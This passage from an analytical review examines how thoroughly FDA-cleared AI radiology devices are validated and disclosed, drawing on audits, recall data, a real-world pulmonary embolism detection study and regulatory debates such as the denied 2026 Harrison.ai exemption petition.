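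Li and colleagues found that the share of summaries mentioning multi-site evidence rose from 20 per cent to more than 50 per cent. Salih and colleagues seem to contradict this, reporting a peak of 45.5 per cent in 2024 and a sharp fall afterwards. However, they began with a keyword search for terms such as "generalisability" and "robustness", which could miss a summary that only names three hospitals. Although they checked some of the summaries without keywords by hand, Li's approach suits this question better. The rise Li found may still partly reflect companies writing more about their tests rather than testing more widely.

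How common multi-site evidence appears also depends on whether one counts studies or products. *Public evidence on AI products for digital pathology* cites an analysis of the radiology market in which only 30 per cent of individual studies used data from several centres, but most products had multi-site evidence once the analysts pooled each product's studies.

Companies also report more about differences between groups of patients. In Lin's audit, 2.5 per cent of devices cleared before 2021 had an assessment of demographic bias, compared with 19.3 per cent of later ones. Salih and colleagues found evidence on fairness, usually subgroup results, in 12.8 per cent of their included summaries from 2021 and 33.5 per cent of those from 2025. The percentages from Salih's group overstate how common this evidence is, because the group had already excluded 586 summaries with no relevant evidence.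 Over the whole period, 130 summaries had evidence on fairness, which is 25 per cent of the 519 they included but 12 per cent of the 1,105 they started with.

Basic descriptions of the patients remain rare. Khunte's team found a reporting rate of 4 per cent for demographics, close to the 4.5 per cent in Lin's larger and later sample. Salih and colleagues also cite a review of 692 devices in which the racial or ethnic makeup of the validation data was reported for 3.6 per cent.

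Sample sizes have not obviously grown either. Lin and colleagues found a median of 300 among the 323 devices with a disclosed size, the same median as in the Stanford audit, and three quarters of the disclosed samples had 700 people or fewer. At most about 80 of the 691 devices (12 per cent) could therefore have had a disclosed sample above 1,000, compared with the 8 per cent that Ebrahimian and colleagues found. The comparison is rough because Lin's abstract refers to training samples, while the results section refers only to sample size.

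### The FDA's list in 2026

Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 authorizations on the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices, with decisions up to June 2026. Radiology accounts for 1,230 of them (76.2 per cent). The agency added 254 radiology entries in 2025 alone, more than twice the sample of 118 that Ebrahimian and colleagues examined for a 13-year period.

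The FDA still authorizes nearly all AI devices through 510(k) clearance, which accounted for 1,553 of the 1,614 authorizations (96.2 per cent) and 1,212 of the 1,230 in radiology (98.5 per cent). The count of 40 De Novo grants understates that route's importance, because 22 of them created product categories in which the FDA later cleared another 181 devices through 510(k).

The FDA's list counts updated versions of a device separately, and Alshahrani found 1,195 devices after merging them. The list is also incomplete because the FDA compiles it mainly by searching its documents for AI-related terms.

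About a quarter of the entries (399) are imaging systems that contain AI, such as ultrasound machines and CT and MRI scanners. Alshahrani points out that users may notice the AI less readily in these machines than in separate software.

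## Whether thin summaries mean thin testing, and how regulation responded

Abdul Rahman Diab and William Lotter of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston argue that an FDA summary with no patient numbers does not necessarily mean the company tested few patients. In a paper published in Radiology: Artificial Intelligence in September 2025, they distinguish the rigour of validation from its transparency and object that critics of the FDA often conflate the two. Both have helped develop FDA-cleared devices, and they rely partly on "unwritten rules" learned from that work, a phrase from the abstract of the paper's preprint, *Rigor and transparency in FDA authorization of AI-enabled medical devices*.

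The opposite mistake is to treat a missing study as one that was not made public. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* cites the audit of 903 devices for the claim that 44 per cent had studies that were not public. That figure appears to combine devices whose makers stated that they ran no clinical study with devices that had no information on whether one was run.

### What the FDA expects to see

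According to AuntMinnie, Diab and Lotter give two reasons why outsiders struggle to learn what evidence the FDA saw. The agency keeps its framework flexible, so it has not written down all the standards it applies to particular kinds of software. AI products also depend heavily on data and can change often. Lotter adds that transparency declines as companies modify a device and file further 510(k)s.

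In Diab and Lotter's experience, the FDA expects validation data from several clinical sites whose data was not used to train the model, and from patients who are demographically representative of the intended population. If that holds generally, many of the 93 devices for which the Stanford audit found no public multi-site assessment had one in their confidential files. Diab and Lotter also suspect that some summaries for quantification software omit tests on patient data.

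They rank study designs by rigour, from nonclinical tests to prospective studies. The table combines their account with published FDA expectations for detection and diagnosis software.

| Type of software | Usual evidence | Change Diab and Lotter want |
|---|---|---|
| Quantification | Patient scans in practice, though guidance implies that phantoms can sometimes be enough | Remove the phantom-only option for AI |
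| Triage | Tests on stored scans | None specific to this type |
| Detection and diagnosis | Standalone tests and reader studies, usually on stored scans | None specific to this type |
| Noise reduction and reconstruction | Standalone measurements, sometimes with a reader study | Require reader studies |
| Interpretation without a radiologist | Prospective studies, judging by other medical fields | Require prospective studies |

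The requirements for detection software are less uniform than the table suggests. *From X-Rays to AI* advises manufacturers of detection and diagnosis products to run both standalone tests and a reader study. The FDA's special controls for detection software, as quoted in AuntMinnie's *FDA finalizes easier rules for CADe software*, require results showing the device improves readers' performance but allow different test designs.

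Diab and Lotter would keep retrospective studies as an option for assistive software. A radiologist still reads the scan, which limits the harm from a wrong output but also makes the benefit depend on how the radiologist responds. The FDA recognises the limits of stored scans here, and its guidance on testing detection software, *Clinical Performance Assessment*, has a section on bias in retrospective reader studies.

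The FDA has released one piece of evidence that supports the two researchers. Carey, in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, reports on every 510(k) that the agency cleared over several years under one product code for detection or diagnosis software. The FDA had first put each one on hold, partly because of deficiencies in the testing methods or results. The final summaries do not show these holds or the reasons for them.

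However, the disclosure covers only one product code, and the FDA made it while defending its own review. It also shows that companies initially submitted tests the agency found inadequate, and that many of these companies already had authorizations for similar software.

### What the objection leaves standing

Outsiders cannot check Diab and Lotter's claims about unpublished testing. The two have inside knowledge of some devices, presumably a small share of the more than 1,000 on the market, and developers of cleared products have an interest in the reputation of clearance. Their account is informed, but it does not establish how companies tested the other devices.

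Their distinction does little to weaken the 2022 review's conclusion, which was about public information. It does more to weaken claims about the quality of the testing itself, such as Zou's. The two sides hardly disagree about prospective testing, since Diab and Lotter accept that assistive radiology AI relies largely on retrospective data.

They want more disclosure than is now provided, through mandatory checklists for reporting validation in 510(k) summaries and a third-party database of validation results, which resembles Ebrahimian's earlier suggestion of using the ACR's website. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* argues for legally mandated public disclosure, partly because voluntary publication is uneven. In its survey, products with a peer-reviewed publication had transparency scores of 22.7 to 60.9 per cent, compared with 6.4 to 11.8 per cent for those without one.

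Buyers may see somewhat more validation evidence than the public does. According to *Image Quality in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper by FDA staff, device labelling typically includes a summary of the premarket validation.

### What recalls show

If poor testing lies behind many thin summaries, devices with thin summaries should have problems more often after clearance. In August 2025, Lee, Kramer and colleagues published *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, which matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database. They found 182 recall events involving 60 devices (6.3 per cent), counting each pairing of a recall number and a device as one event. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of the events. Companies began 79 of the recalls within a year of clearance, about double the rate reported for 510(k)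 devices in general.

Lee and colleagues found that devices with no clinical validation reported in their FDA summaries had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for type of manufacturer, clearance period and medical specialty. Because the study relied on those summaries, it cannot distinguish untested devices from devices whose makers wrote little about their tests, which is Diab and Lotter's complaint. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* omits this limitation and describes the devices as approved without clinical validation.

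Other differences between devices could also produce the link. Many of the listed devices are scanners and other imaging systems, and Alshahrani found that seven large manufacturers account for 72 per cent of these. A company may recall a scanner for a fault that has nothing to do with its AI, and the scanner's summary may well report no clinical study. The recalls included 14 for physical hazards and 13 for biochemical ones.

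Recalls were more strongly associated with public ownership of the manufacturer (odds ratio 5.9) than with missing validation. Publicly traded companies accounted for 53 per cent of the devices but nearly 99 per cent of the recalled units. These companies may sell more units, or detect and report more faults. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for sales or for whether a device was a scanner or standalone software. The link they found between missing validation and recalls is a good reason to look more closely at poorly documented devices, but it is weak evidence that clinical studies would have prevented the recalls.

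### One company's test against two years of practice

A more direct check is to compare a product's premarket results with its results in use. *Multi-Site Real-World Performance of Commercial AI for Pulmonary and Incidental Pulmonary Embolism* (Mansuri, Chavoshi and colleagues, 2026) does this for two Aidoc products for detecting pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the lung's arteries, usually a clot. The study used scans from a 17-facility academic health system between April 2023 and April 2025.

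The first product flags suspected embolisms on scans that doctors ordered to look for one. On 30,678 of these scans, its sensitivity was 86.8 per cent, against 94.9 per cent in the FDA submission, and its specificity was 99.1 per cent. Mansuri and colleagues give the submitted specificity as 90.1 per cent in their discussion but 94.0 per cent in their introduction. The introduction is almost certainly right, because detecting 203 of 214 positive cases and clearing 268 of 285 negative ones would produce 94.9 and 94.0 per cent, and those cases add up to the 499 in the company's test.

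The second product looks for emboli on CT scans taken for other reasons. It found 336 of 457 (73.5 per cent), compared with 89.7 per cent in its submission, and its specificity was again higher than the submitted figure.

The first product's specificity was higher in practice than in its submission, so the software may not simply have got worse. Of the 30,678 scans, 3,279 showed an embolism. At the rates in the submission, the product would have missed about 170 of them and raised about 1,630 false alarms. In practice it missed about 430 and raised about 240. A change in the threshold for flagging a scan could produce this pattern even if the algorithm was just as good at distinguishing scans with an embolism from those without.

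Mansuri and colleagues call the comparison illustrative, not like for like. They could not confirm that the hospitals ran the version described in the submission, and the patients differed from those in the company's test. They also took the correct answers from radiologists' reports that a language model had sorted. The radiologists could see the software's flags when they wrote those reports, which probably raised its measured sensitivity.

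The breakdown by type of embolism is the most useful result for the dispute over transparency. Sensitivity was 99.3 per cent for saddle emboli, which are large clots lodged where the main lung artery divides, 72.9 per cent for emboli in the small subsegmental branches, and 65.3 per cent for emboli that were not acute. The 510(k) summary does not report the location or acuity of the emboli, the patients' demographics or the clinical setting. A radiologist could not have learned from it which cases the product was likely to miss, even though the company had run a reasonable test and published the overall score.

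The mix of cases may not explain the whole gap, because even among acute emboli, sensitivity was 89.7 per cent, below the lower confidence limit of 91.0 per cent in the company's test. Sensitivity fell less in a 2025 meta-analysis of FDA-approved embolism algorithms cited by Mansuri and colleagues, from 91 per cent in internal tests to 89 per cent in external ones, while specificity fell from 94 to 88 per cent.

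### What the FDA and the ACR have done

The FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices resolves the 2022 review's complaint that no such list was available, but it does much less to address the missing evidence. Each entry gives only the decision date, submission number, device name, company, review panel and product code, so a reader still has to open the device's summary to look for validation evidence.

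FDA staff took up the wider problem in *Transparency of artificial intelligence/machine learning-enabled medical devices* (Shick, Webber and colleagues, 2024), a paper on a public workshop the agency held in October 2021. They report that healthcare providers wanted detailed public summaries that included the characteristics of the patients in the validation data. Industry participants thought manuals, training and their existing relationships with users were sufficient, and worried about disclosing proprietary information. Shick and colleagues acknowledge that manufacturers write much of the device information on the FDA's website or are its main audience. The workshop took place two months before the 2022 review appeared online, and the paper does not cite the review.

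In June 2024 the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts issued joint principles on transparency for these devices (cited in *Accuracy Is Not Risk*, 2026). In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on AI-enabled software. It suggests there that companies describe their validation data in the public summary, for example with a model card, a short structured fact sheet. According to *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI*, however, the FDA treats transparency in the draft as one of several "important factors" and not as a requirement.

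Alshahrani still described the guidance as a draft in November 2026. FDA guidance is not binding even when final, so a company could keep omitting the number of patients unless the agency insisted.

The ACR's catalogue, AI Central, has many of the same gaps because the college builds it mainly from 510(k) summaries, although it also includes model cards and information about training. The college also offers AI-Lab, which lets hospitals test algorithms on their own scans, and the Assess-AI registry, which collects performance data from many sites after deployment. In Health Imaging's *Concerns raised over how hospitals can validate radiology AI algorithms*, Bibb Allen, a co-author of the 2022 review, gives the example of a portable X-ray machine whose collapsed-lung detector becomes less accurate after a software upgrade. A registry that tracked each machine could help the hospital find the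 cause.

### The petition to skip 510(k) review

In October 2025, while critics were asking for more public evidence, the Australian company Harrison.ai petitioned the FDA to exempt some new products from 510(k) review. The exemption would have covered triage, detection and diagnosis products from companies with an earlier clearance for similar software. In return, those companies would have had to monitor the products' performance after sale and restrict them to sites with a training programme.

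Harrison.ai had a commercial interest, but its argument about delay deserved consideration, because patients miss the benefits of an effective product while it awaits clearance. Its *Closing the AI Innovation Gap* cites a projected shortage of up to 42,000 American radiologists by 2033 and estimates that AI assists with only about 1 per cent of diagnostic radiology tasks in the United States. According to AuntMinnie's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*, the company also argued in its petition that manufacturers offer American hospitals reduced versions of their products because clearance is burdensome.

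The ACR warned that exempted products would have no 510(k) summaries at all. If the FDA granted the petition, the college wanted it to require public model cards and summaries of monitoring results. It also suggested that the agency could replace requirements for improved reader performance with standalone criteria, which are less rigorous, provided that only qualified physicians used the software.

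The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2026) opposed the petition outright and urged the FDA to make developers disclose subgroup analyses and the sources and composition of their validation data.

The FDA denied the petition on 1 April 2026. It rejected the argument that radiologists would readily notice the software's errors. In screening mammography, for example, a doctor often cannot tell whether a flag is correct without a biopsy. Al-Faruque (2026), in *This Week at FDA*, reports that the agency also concluded it could not legally grant the exemption. The FDA instead pointed companies to predetermined change control plans, which let them get specified updates cleared in advance. The decision kept the public summaries but did not add to them.

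### A three-stage proposal and its costs

Abulibdeh and colleagues want companies to produce evidence in stages, which AuntMinnie quotes as follows:

1. Before clearance, retrospective validation on diverse datasets, with mandatory reporting of demographics.
2. Around the time of clearance, prospective studies of at least 500 patients in real clinical workflows.
3. After clearance, outcome trials at several centres with at least 2,000 patients and subgroup analyses planned in advance.

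The first stage would require the least extra work, since many companies already test on stored scans, and it would close part of the gap that Ebrahimian and colleagues found. The second would be a large change, since 73.5 per cent of the registered trials that Abulibdeh's group found had fewer than 500 patients. AuntMinnie's summary puts this stage before clearance, but the researchers' wording is "around clearance". The stage would delay products much less if companies could finish the study while selling them.

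The total burden could still be high. If each of the 254 radiology entries from 2025 had needed its own studies, companies would have had to enrol at least 127,000 patients for the second stage and 508,000 for the third. Some entries are updated versions, so the real burden would probably be lower, but small companies would find it hardest to bear. A company might also replace its algorithm before a long trial had finished.

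A fixed number of patients is also a crude standard. In the Emory-led embolism study, only about 1.2 per cent of the routine scans showed a confirmed incidental embolism. A prospective study of 500 similar patients would include about six cases, and a study of 2,000 would include about 25. Both are far too few for a precise estimate of sensitivity. A trial measuring outcomes such as death may also need more than 2,000 patients. Detecting a fall in mortality from 5 to 4 per cent with the usual 80 per cent power would take about 6,700 patients in each arm.

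Abulibdeh and colleagues say they do not want to slow innovation, and most of the evidence they propose could come after clearance. Companies would then need a reason to finish collecting it. Lee and colleagues suggest clearances that expire unless the company supplies confirmatory data, while Abulibdeh's group suggests that insurers could tie payment to demonstrated benefit. Hospitals have little money of their own for such studies, and the ACR notes that radiology practices receive no dedicated payment for validating or monitoring AI.

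Diab and Lotter's proposal would cost less because it requires prospective studies only for software that interprets images without a radiologist. It is probably the better rule for clearance. Outcome trials make the most sense for widely used triage and diagnosis products, where a change in practice could affect many patients.
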